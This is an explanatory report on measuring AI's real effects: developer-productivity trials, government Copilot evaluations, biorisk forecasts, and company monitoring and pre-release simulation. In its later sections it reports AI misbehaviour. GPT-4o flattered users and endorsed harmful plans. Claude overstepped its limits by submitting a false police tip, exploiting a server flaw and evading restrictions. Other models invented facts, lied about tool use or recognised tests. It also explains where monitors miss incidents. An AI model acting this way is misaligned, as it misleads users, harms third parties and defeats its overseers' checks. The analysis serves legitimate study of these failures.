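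Screen recordings showed that when developers could use AI, they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions. Some said that working with AI took less effort, so they may have thought they were faster because the work felt easier, although Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence either way.

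Critics objected that most of the developers were still learning to use Cursor, which only 44 per cent of them had tried before. If so, the trial may have measured how AI affects beginners, as in a competency trap. Becker and colleagues saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use, but that is only about a week's work. They also warned against generalising, because the setting was hard for AI. The projects were old and very large, with strict standards, and the developers already knew the code well. These objections limit what can be concluded from the trial about AI tools in general, but they do much less to explain why developers who had just spent weeks using the tools still thought they had saved time.

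### When developers refuse to work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools. METR (2026) reports results from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
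| New developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new estimates show that AI saved time, but neither rules out a small slowdown. METR doesn't trust them, mainly because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. More of them turned down the trial because they would have had to do half their tasks by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so developers gave up less money by refusing. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 per cent said they had left out some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One described avoiding jobs that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand.

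Randomly assigning tasks to be done with or without AI cannot correct for tasks that never enter the trial. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI cuts 60 of them to nine hours and the other 40 to four hours, so it saves 30 per cent of the time overall. If the developer withholds 25 of the 40 tasks that AI speeds up most and submits the rest, the trial will on average find a saving of only 20 per cent.

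| | Tasks | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the developer's work | 100 | 1,000 | 700 | 30% |
| Tasks submitted to the trial | 75 | 750 | 600 | 20% |

The trial would correctly measure a saving of 20 per cent on the submitted tasks and miss a third of the true effect.

Some developers also left tasks unfinished when the coin toss ruled out AI, and one completed none of those tasks. If they abandoned the slower tasks, work without AI would look faster than it was. Time had also become harder to record, because developers who used AI agents, which carry out a whole job on their own, often worked on something else while they waited.

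METR concludes that its estimates are probably too low, and that developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier. It regards the data as only very weak evidence of the size of that increase.

The argument that the estimates are too low assumes that developers can tell which tasks AI will speed up. The first trial gives some reason to doubt this, since the developers in it also expected AI to save them time and were wrong. Developers who refuse to work without AI show what they believe about it, and those with the strongest beliefs are now the hardest to test.

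*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a re-analysis by the blogger TFD (2026), offers some support for METR's assumption. It uses the forecasts developers made before each coin toss. The measured time saving was 12 per cent on tasks where developers expected AI to save at least an hour, 5 per cent on other tasks, and 6 per cent over the whole trial. Developers therefore seem to have had some idea of where AI would help, though TFD chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it made the difference larger, and gave no margins of error.

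TFD then assumed that half of the relevant work was missing from the trial and that AI helped with that half about as much as it did in the trial's best cases. This raised the estimated saving to 20 per cent. The figure is a rough guess, and the true saving could be higher, because AI may have helped more with the missing tasks than with any that METR observed.

Researchers can avoid the problem of refusals by studying work that people have already done, but they then cannot compare it with the same work done without AI. Epoch AI, a research group, examined contributions to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Between the third quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, the share of contributors' working days rated at 12 or more hours of effort rose from 7 to 25 per cent. This suggests that AI was speeding people up, but Epoch AI acknowledges that it had no measure of how long an engineer without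 AI would have taken.

METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, or giving every developer the same tasks. It could also assign each person to use AI for everything or for nothing, which would stop developers from choosing tasks to suit the trial but might lead even more of them to refuse.

### Speed and value

Between February and April 2026, METR also surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR asked in three ways how much more valuable their work had become, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

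Speed and value can differ because people take on new work when it becomes cheap. METR gives the example of somebody who spends a tenth of the week building a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Without AI, that week's output would have taken:

(0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × 30) = 3.9 weeks

This person can honestly report working 3.9 times as fast, but without AI they would not have built the website at all. If the website is worth no more than the ordinary work it displaced, AI has not made the week's work more valuable.

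Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed took part, and they may have had unusually strong views on AI. Respondents who used AI more, or had used it for longer, reported larger gains. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. METR leans towards the explanation that its staff knew about the earlier trial and so gave lower, more accurate answers. But they may have lowered their answers too far, or they may do work that AI helps with less.

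METR looked closely at seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It found public examples of work by only two of them, and was confident that both had exaggerated.

Respondents also estimated what their gain had been a year earlier, in March 2025, and the median was 1.3 times. The developers in the first trial, which was under way at about that time, believed they had saved 20 per cent of their time, equivalent to working 1.25 times as fast. The median estimate in the survey is therefore close to what those developers believed and far from what METR measured. The two groups did different work and answered different questions, so the match may be partly coincidence.

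Surveys are still cheap, and they can cover people who would never agree to work without AI. METR recommends that AI companies surveying their own staff ask about value as well as speed, and put the questions to managers or productivity researchers.

### Twenty-six minutes a day

The UK government gave 20,000 civil servants access to Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office software, from October to December 2024. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) puts the average time saved at 26 minutes a day, or about 13 working days a year. According to ITPro's *Civil servants started using Microsoft Copilot to speed up admin tasks*, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the trial showed significant productivity gains.

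Staff estimated how much time Copilot saved them on an average day by choosing from a set of ranges, and the analysts used the midpoint of each range. Nobody timed the work. The lowest option was "none or less than 5 minutes", so staff whom Copilot had slowed down had no way to report it. Suppose a tool saves half of its users 20 minutes a day and slows the other half down by 20 minutes. Its average effect is zero, but if every loss is counted as zero, the average will come out as a saving of 10 minutes. The analysts also counted the top answer, "more than an hour", as 60 minutes, which would make the average too low if many people saved more.

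Only 7,115 people answered. If the other licence holders had saved no time, the average saving would fall to about 9 minutes. That is an extreme assumption, but the respondents seem to have been keener on Copilot than their colleagues. Only 2 per cent of them had never used it, whereas in any 30-day period about 20 per cent of licence holders did not use it.

One department in the trial, the Department for Business and Trade, looked more closely at its own 1,000 licences in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). For a week, staff kept a diary of how long each task took with Copilot, how long they thought it would have taken without it, whether they used Copilot's output, and whether they would have done the task at all without a licence. The analysts counted the time spent as a loss if staff had thrown the output away or had done the task only because they had Copilot.

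| Task | Hours saved, as reported | Hours saved, after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Summarising research | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Data analysis | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Writing an email | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Presentations | 0.8 | 0 |
| Generating images | 1.5 | −0.5 |

The adjustments cut the average saving per recorded task from about an hour to a little under half an hour. They probably discount new tasks too heavily, since some of those must have been worth doing, but they show how much of the reported saving came from work that nobody would otherwise have done or from output that nobody used.

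Staff recorded just under one task per working day, so even the adjusted diaries imply a saving of about 25 minutes a day, almost the same as the cross-government survey. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both figures depend on people's guesses about working without Copilot and come from the roughly one-third of licence holders who replied. Staff who had volunteered for the trial supplied 82 per cent of the diaries.

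The department therefore watched 11 people do set tasks, some with Copilot and some without. Copilot users summarised reports in under 13 minutes, compared with nearly 42 for the others, and wrote better summaries. They were slightly faster at writing emails. They made slides about eight minutes faster, but their slides scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, while those made without Copilot scored 5. In Excel they were slower and less accurate, although the diaries had shown a time saving for data analysis.

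The Department for Business and Trade took the general similarity between the diaries and the observed tasks as a sign that bias had little effect on the reported savings. That is too generous, since the results on two of the four tasks conflicted with the diaries. But each group had only two or three people, so the sessions can't show that the diaries were wrong either.

The department found no robust evidence that the time saved had made anyone more productive. This does not show that productivity failed to rise, because the evaluation collected little data on the question. Some staff said they used the spare time for more strategic work, and others for training or a lunchtime walk. Any effect would probably also have been hard to see, because Microsoft's records show an average of only 1.14 Copilot actions per licence per working day.

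A third evaluation, the Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026), added a comparison group. Analysts surveyed 1,716 users and 2,535 staff without a licence, and adjusted for differences in their jobs, backgrounds and enthusiasm for AI. They estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks. This appears to be an average across the tasks, not a total for the day, so readers can't safely compare it with the earlier figure of 26 minutes. The estimated savings on searching for information (26 minutes) and writing emails (25 minutes) add up to far more than 19.

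The comparison group improves the estimate, which no longer depends entirely on users imagining their work without Copilot. But the licences went to people who volunteered early or whose managers or colleagues nominated them. As with the insurance company's drafting tool, analysts can adjust only for recorded differences between the groups. The Department for Work and Pensions acknowledges this limitation and that every outcome was self-reported.

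None of these evaluations shows that Copilot failed to save time, and some saving on written work seems likely. The government could have measured the effect more precisely at little extra cost. It had fewer licences than staff, so it could have allocated all of them by lottery and then compared the work of staff who received one with the work of those who didn't.

### Too low on the test, too high in the laboratory

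Users and forecasters in METR's first trial overestimated how much AI was helping, but experts on biology have underestimated what it could do. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 forecasters with strong tournament records, when AI would match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The median answer was after 2030.

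The researchers found that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached that level in April 2025. Time reported that virologists with doctorates averaged 22.1 per cent on questions in their own areas, while o3 scored 43.8 per cent.

These were forecasts, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* says that AI reached some of the levels they covered within months of the survey. An expert who thought AI was more than five years from matching the virologists had probably misjudged the models already on sale. The error also mattered for policy, because the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 per cent, but at 1.5 per cent if AI could match the virologists.

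In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how much AI models help people do laboratory work, which a model's high test score does not show. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on a series of biology tasks without human guidance. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to have access to leading AI models and the internet, and the rest to have only the internet.

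Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). So few people finished that the difference means little. The AI group made somewhat better partial progress, with more people than in the other group reaching each of 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The range was 0.74 to 2.62 times, so a modest benefit is plausible but a very large one is not.

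Seventy-seven forecasters predicted the results before they came out. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues compared the forecasts of virologists, biosecurity experts and superforecasters, who are people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects. These are the median forecasts of how many people would complete the core tasks.

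| | Internet only | With AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% | +10 points |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% | +8 points |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | +15 points |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points |

If the forecast of 27 per cent had been right, about 21 people in the AI group would have finished instead of four. The superforecasters were the most accurate and the virologists the least, but the groups were small, so the differences between them could be partly due to chance.

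Parry and colleagues suggest that skill in forecasting may have helped more than knowledge of the subject. The last column of the table shows that the virologists expected AI to add about 10 percentage points, hardly more than the superforecasters did. Their large error was to think that nearly a third of the novices would succeed without AI, perhaps because people who have done laboratory work for years forget how hard it was to learn.

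### Where expertise helped

Estimates of AI's effect on people's work were too high wherever researchers measured the effect well enough to tell, while the clearest error about AI's abilities was an underestimate. These errors are compatible because a model taking a test gets a well-posed question and has its answer marked, but a novice using one in a laboratory has to work out what to ask, recognise bad answers and carry out the steps by hand. In the laboratory trial, the models often gave wrong answers on one of the core tasks, and the novices struggled to get accurate ones.

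Machine-learning experts forecast the result of METR's first trial no better than economists did, so expertise in AI did not help. Knowing the particular work helped a little. The developers' forecasts missed the measured result by 43 percentage points, compared with 57 or 58 for the outsiders, but the developers still expected a gain where there was a loss. By contrast, the virologists made the worst forecasts even though they knew the work best.

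Using AI changed people's beliefs about it more in the laboratory trial than in METR's. METR's developers expected AI to save 24 per cent of their time and, after many hours of use, had lowered their estimate only to 20 per cent. In the laboratory, novices with AI became less convinced between the second and eighth weeks that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. The novices with AI may have had clearer feedback than the developers, since most of them could see that they had not finished the tasks, whereas the developers usually did finish and could judge only by the time taken.

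## What AI companies learn from their own users and logs

Trials of AI tools usually follow a few dozen or a few hundred people for several weeks. The companies that run the tools can examine millions of conversations, test new versions on live users, and search their records for misbehaviour. Few of the militaries or regulators described so far had nearly as much information about a technology in use. But most of this information covers what appeared on the screen, and many of the important effects happen away from it.

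### What a company can see

| Source | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | What people asked and how the model replied | Whether they acted on the reply, and what happened if they did |
| Ratings | Whether users liked a reply | Whether it was correct or good for them |
| A/B tests | How two versions differ on whatever the company records | Effects that it doesn't record or that appear later |
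| Complaints | Problems that users notice | Problems they don't notice, and harm to people who never used the product |
| Automated monitors | Behaviour that somebody designed them to recognise | Unfamiliar behaviour |

An A/B test is the best of these for measuring the effect of a change. The company gives a new version to a random group of users and compares them with users who still have the old one. Random assignment avoids the selection effect that misled the insurance manager. But both groups use the product, so the test can't show whether people are better off than they would be without AI.

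Harm to people who don't use a company's model is especially hard for the company to see. Somebody who loses money to a fraudulent email may not know that a model wrote it, and has no account through which to complain. Companies also can't see how people use copies of a model once its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) are published. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can't recall such a model, and that people can remove its safeguards fairly easily and run it where nobody is monitoring them. People with something to hide have good reason to prefer these copies, so they may be underrepresented in a company's own logs.

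Some AI companies try to estimate what would have happened without their products. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes people who misused the company's Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic considers the speed, scale and depth of their activities to judge how much more harm they did with AI than they would have done without it. The logs show what an attacker asked for, but Anthropic has to infer how the attack would have gone with other tools, and it can do this only for the attackers it caught.

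### The evaluation gap

Companies also test their models before release, but the results do not reliably predict how useful or how risky a system will be in real use. Bengio, Clare and colleagues call this the *evaluation gap* and trace it to three weaknesses in the tests.

Many tests don't measure the ability they are supposed to. In a multiple-choice exam, for example, a model can sometimes reach the right answer by a shortcut that would be useless in practice. Models can also perform worse in a test than elsewhere, and they increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

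Even a good test may poorly predict what happens with real users. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, models trained to sound warm and empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as agreeing with false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores were similar to those of more reliable models. In another study, researchers examined more than 300,000 real medical interactions and found that models with strong scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers.

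Finally, testers can't think of everything. Researchers have got round a model's safety training simply by putting a harmful request in the past tense.

Tests can make a model look more useful than it is, as well as safer. Bengio and colleagues think that tests often overstate practical value. Their view is consistent with a laboratory trial in which novices gained little from models that scored very well on virology tests.

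### The update that flattered users

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. AI researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks.

The new version generally did well on the automated tests, which cover subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality, and the small number of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each model before release, and some of them said that this one "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style and did not explicitly mention sycophancy, although staff had been discussing that risk for a while. None of the tests used to approve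 a launch measured sycophancy. Other researchers at the company were studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of the approval process.

OpenAI had to weigh good numbers against a vague unease, and it decided to launch because users in the A/B test had responded well.

The A/B test was a fair comparison, but it relied on a poor proxy. In a hypothetical test with the same flaw, 100 of 1,000 conversations are with people who describe an unwise plan, such as giving up a medicine they need. The new version is slightly better at ordinary requests, but it praises the unwise plans.

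| | Approving ratings, old version | Approving ratings, new version |
|---|---|---|
| 900 ordinary conversations | 540 | 558 |
| 100 conversations about an unwise plan | 40 | 80 |
| Total | 580 | 638 |

Approval rises by 10 per cent, but 40 of the 58 extra approving ratings come from conversations in which the new version gave worse advice. Someone who looked at the 100 conversations separately would see the problem, but they would first have to think of doing so.

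OpenAI had made this kind of error more likely by using similar information in training. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the company relied partly on user approval both to train the model and to test it. OpenAI's early assessment was that this reward and several other changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main training signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), says that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

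OpenAI corrected the problem quickly. It finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April and watched how people used it over the weekend. By Sunday it was clear something was wrong, and that night the company changed the standing instructions it gives the model. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The US Navy had needed 21 months to repair its torpedo. Flattery is easy to notice because it appears in the reply itself, and ChatGPT had a very large number of users. An update that gave slightly worse advice in the same tone might have lasted much longer.

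Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting its automated tests and A/B results over its testers. That is easier to say now that we know the testers were right. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and it doesn't say in its account how often testers had felt uneasy about an update that turned out well. A more serious criticism, which doesn't depend on hindsight, is that OpenAI approved launches without testing for sycophancy, even though it had discussed the risk and discouraged sycophancy in its published rules for model behaviour.

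OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality block a launch, even when the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even small changes along with their known limitations.

OpenAI had also learned that people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year earlier. A user's approval may indicate tolerably well whether code works, but it is a worse guide to whether somebody should leave a marriage. The same rating can therefore become a poorer measure of answer quality as people find new uses for a product.

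### A false tip to the police

The problem with GPT-4o was discovered within days because users could see it. A company may take much longer to notice what its model does on somebody else's website.

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks and carry them out on randomly chosen web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site that collects information about unsolved murders, and the model filled in the form as if it might know something about one of the killings. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

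The police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the tip, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Most of the delay seems to have come before the company knew about the tip. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) cites a TechCrunch report that Anthropic discovered the tip more than two months after the model sent it. If so, at most 19 days passed between the discovery and the call to the police. Mandatory incident reports could shorten only the delay after discovery.

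The spam filter prevented most of the harm and also a complaint. If detectives had wasted a week on the tip, they might have traced it and contacted Anthropic in July. A lack of complaints can therefore mean that a model did nothing wrong, that something else caught the mistake, or that the victim never learned where it came from.

Anthropic should also have had unusually good information in this case. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers the company's own tests and work, not what customers did with Claude. The company presumably had the evidence in its files long before anyone examined it, as the RAF did with its bombing photographs.

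The report describes four kinds of action. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, bypassed restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its page-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* (2026), the company considers these cases less severe than some earlier incidents and says they had minimal real-world impact. That judgment covers the cases it had identified. More harmful ones would probably be easier to find, since somebody would be more likely to complain, but a search that took two months to find a false police report may have missed others.

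Searching the logs is difficult because serious incidents are rare. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes another search, for tests in which a model had reached the open internet by mistake. The search found four cases, about one for every 120 million transcripts. No team could read all 481 million, so a company has to rely on automated monitors. Even a monitor that wrongly flagged one transcript in 100,000 would have produced about 4,800 false alarms alongside the four real cases. Making it less sensitive would reduce the false alarms but might also miss some of the four real ones.

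Anthropic responded by changing its training and cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). This protects other people's websites, but the company can no longer directly observe in these tests how a model behaves on a real one.

### Replaying old conversations

In June 2026 OpenAI published a five-step method called Deployment Simulation, which uses past conversations to forecast how a new model will behave. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) summarises the method, and a longer paper gives the details.

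1. Researchers draw a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. For each kind of misbehaviour, an AI grader with fixed instructions counts the replies that show it. The resulting rate is the forecast.
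5. After the release, the same grader counts the misbehaviour in real conversations, and the researchers compare the two rates.

If 30 of 200,000 simulated replies are bad, the forecast is 15 per 100,000. The size of the error is a ratio:

error = forecast ÷ actual rate, or actual rate ÷ forecast, whichever is larger

If the actual rate were 10 per 100,000, the forecast would be wrong by a factor of 1.5, the median error in OpenAI's tests.

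In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from August 2025 to March 2026, and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Some of their forecasts for GPT-5.4 were very accurate, and others were far off.

| Misbehaviour, per 100,000 replies | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
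|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about the use of tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Inventing facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 13 | 11 | 32 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

Calculator hacking means using a web browser to do arithmetic while presenting it as a search. The forecast for it was 21 times too low.

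### How good the forecasts were

OpenAI emphasises that the simulation correctly predicted whether a problem would become more or less common 92 per cent of the time (12 of 13 cases). OpenAI's existing method, which tests each model on prompts that have caused trouble before, was right 54 per cent of the time (7 of 13). With so few cases, the simulation's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 64 per cent to nearly 100 per cent.

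The 13 cases also include only kinds of forbidden content whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Large changes matter most, but nobody knows before a release which rates will change that much. Across all 27 comparisons, the simulation was right 20 times (74 per cent) and the existing method 16 times (59 per cent). These figures are probably a better guide to how far a company could trust the next forecast.

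The simulation did less well against a simpler method, which assumed that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the last one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation's predictions were closer in 11 of the 20 categories but no more accurate overall. They were closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed a lot, but in only 3 of the other 9. A developer could reasonably use the simulation to look for large changes and be sceptical when it predicts a small one.

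Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts before the release of GPT-5.4. They then improved the simulator and filed new forecasts six weeks later, when the model was already in use but before they had looked at the results. The main figures come from these later forecasts. The researchers disclose this and also corrected a copying error that had made their method look better.

The researchers could partly explain the largest errors. When they had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations, the simulated rates still differed from the real ones, so the simulator itself was introducing error. They calculate that without this problem, the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. They have since changed the part of the system they suspect, but only forecasts for later models can show whether the change worked.

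The method does seem to deal with one cause of the evaluation gap, models' ability to recognise tests. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 which conversations were tests, it labelled as tests about 5 per cent of real conversations, 5 per cent of simulated ones and at least 98.9 per cent of those from each group of traditional tests.

### What a replay leaves out

The simulation uses prompts that people wrote for an older model, so it can miss what new users, or old users with new ideas, will ask of a better one. OpenAI's recent discovery that people wanted personal advice from ChatGPT is an example of such a change. Using the latest conversations would help, but they won't include requests for things people don't yet know a model can do.

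The sample is also limited to ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It leaves out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and software that other companies build on OpenAI's models. A person planning a crime might well choose one of the excluded options.

Rare harms are another difficulty, because OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. If each had sent only one message a week, something that happened once in 200,000 messages would have happened 2,500 times a week. A simulation of a million conversations would have less than a 10 per cent chance of including even one example of a failure that occurs once in 10 million. OpenAI accepts that it still needs people to attack its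 models deliberately and look for dangerous failures.

The third step, the search for new kinds of misbehaviour, has had one encouraging success but little testing. The researchers found that it would have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which the behaviour first appeared. But they already knew about calculator hacking, it was fairly common, and it was the only new kind of misbehaviour they knew of in the period they studied.

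A grader's mistakes can also go unnoticed, because the same grader produces both the forecast and the figure that checks it. If it misses about half of the flattering replies in both the simulation and real use, the two rates will agree, but both will be too low. Having people independently read a random sample of replies would help reveal such mistakes.

Replaying conversations is harder when a model acts on websites or files, as Claude did. Running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm the researchers want to predict. OpenAI therefore had a second model imitate the tools' responses, using records of the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time and other aids. It tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which its own employees had used AI for programming. When a third model was shown a real and a simulated session and asked to pick the real one, it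 chose wrongly 49.5 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Imitating a police website in the same way could show whether a model would submit a false tip, without any tip reaching the police, but OpenAI has so far tested the technique mainly on programming.

Outsiders can run a less accurate version of the simulation with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its predictions were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent private data. With WildChat, the researchers could tell which of two models would misbehave less about 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by guessing.

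Even a perfect forecast would only count bad replies, not measure their effects on users. OpenAI simulates one reply at a time, after finding in early experiments that longer exchanges did little to improve its estimates. A reply that tells someone to stop taking a necessary medicine counts once, whether the person ignores the advice or follows it and ends up in hospital.

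## Outside audits of what AI companies say about their own research speed

AI companies use their models in their own research, so they can study one important effect of the technology by questioning their own staff. If AI helps to build better AI, a company may improve its models faster than anyone can check them. Anthropic's safety policy therefore includes a threshold for research speed. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the version in force since July 2026. Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause.

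The company has to make that judgment itself. In 2026 METR, which ran the trials with software developers, checked how Anthropic was making it.

### A survey of 16 staff

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. The model scored too well on most of the company's automated tests for them to reveal much, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. On the crucial question, Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

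METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains why this was weak evidence. Sixteen people is a small sample, and the lowest answer they could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". The result would have looked just as reassuring if all 16 had put the chance at 40 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

The wording may also have encouraged low answers. Staff read at the start of the survey that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached a higher danger level. The key question appeared in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

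Five employees at first chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them, and four settled on the lowest answer. The fifth never directly answered the question, but Anthropic counted that person among those who thought the model fell short. METR saw only summaries of these exchanges and found no sign of strong pressure.

Following up on only one kind of answer can distort a survey even if nobody feels pressured. Suppose that 40 of 100 employees think a model meets the threshold and 60 think it doesn't, and that one in ten of each group misreads the question and ticks the wrong box. Then 42 people will answer yes, six of them by mistake. If the company talks only to those 42, it will correct the six mistakes but miss the four people who answered no by mistake. The final count will be 36, which is further from the true 40 than the original 42 was.

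METR also doubted that staff could judge AI's effect on their work, because the developers in its first trial had overestimated it. But the survey's wording and follow-up would tend to make the model look less capable, so the survey could have been wrong in either direction.

Even a better survey would have left a gap in the argument, because Anthropic had asked whether AI could fully replace a researcher, and research can speed up a great deal before that happens. If AI wrote the code, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose what to study, progress could be much faster without anyone's whole job being automated.

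METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of its own tests and because the model had been on sale for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. METR said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's original report.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic published its next risk report in August. By then Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into the company's products and systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research significantly, though "not yet by a factor of 2".

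*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public report with the private version METR read, in which the company was less sure. Anthropic's private central estimate was a speed-up of just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private report.

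The public wording was consistent with a figure of 1.97, but few readers would have guessed from it that Anthropic's estimate was so close to its own threshold, or that the company thought it might already have passed that threshold. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

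### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published a broader study on the same day. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported for the Associated Press that Anthropic had invited METR to look at internal data and interview staff while the company prepared to sell shares to the public. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and records of AI use. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free during the work.

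METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The conclusion applies to well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and checkable answers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) sets out the main figures.

| Basis of the estimate | Progress since October 2025, as a multiple of the earlier rate |
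|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's benchmark index | 1.9 (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, analysed in other ways | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |

### How the index measures progress

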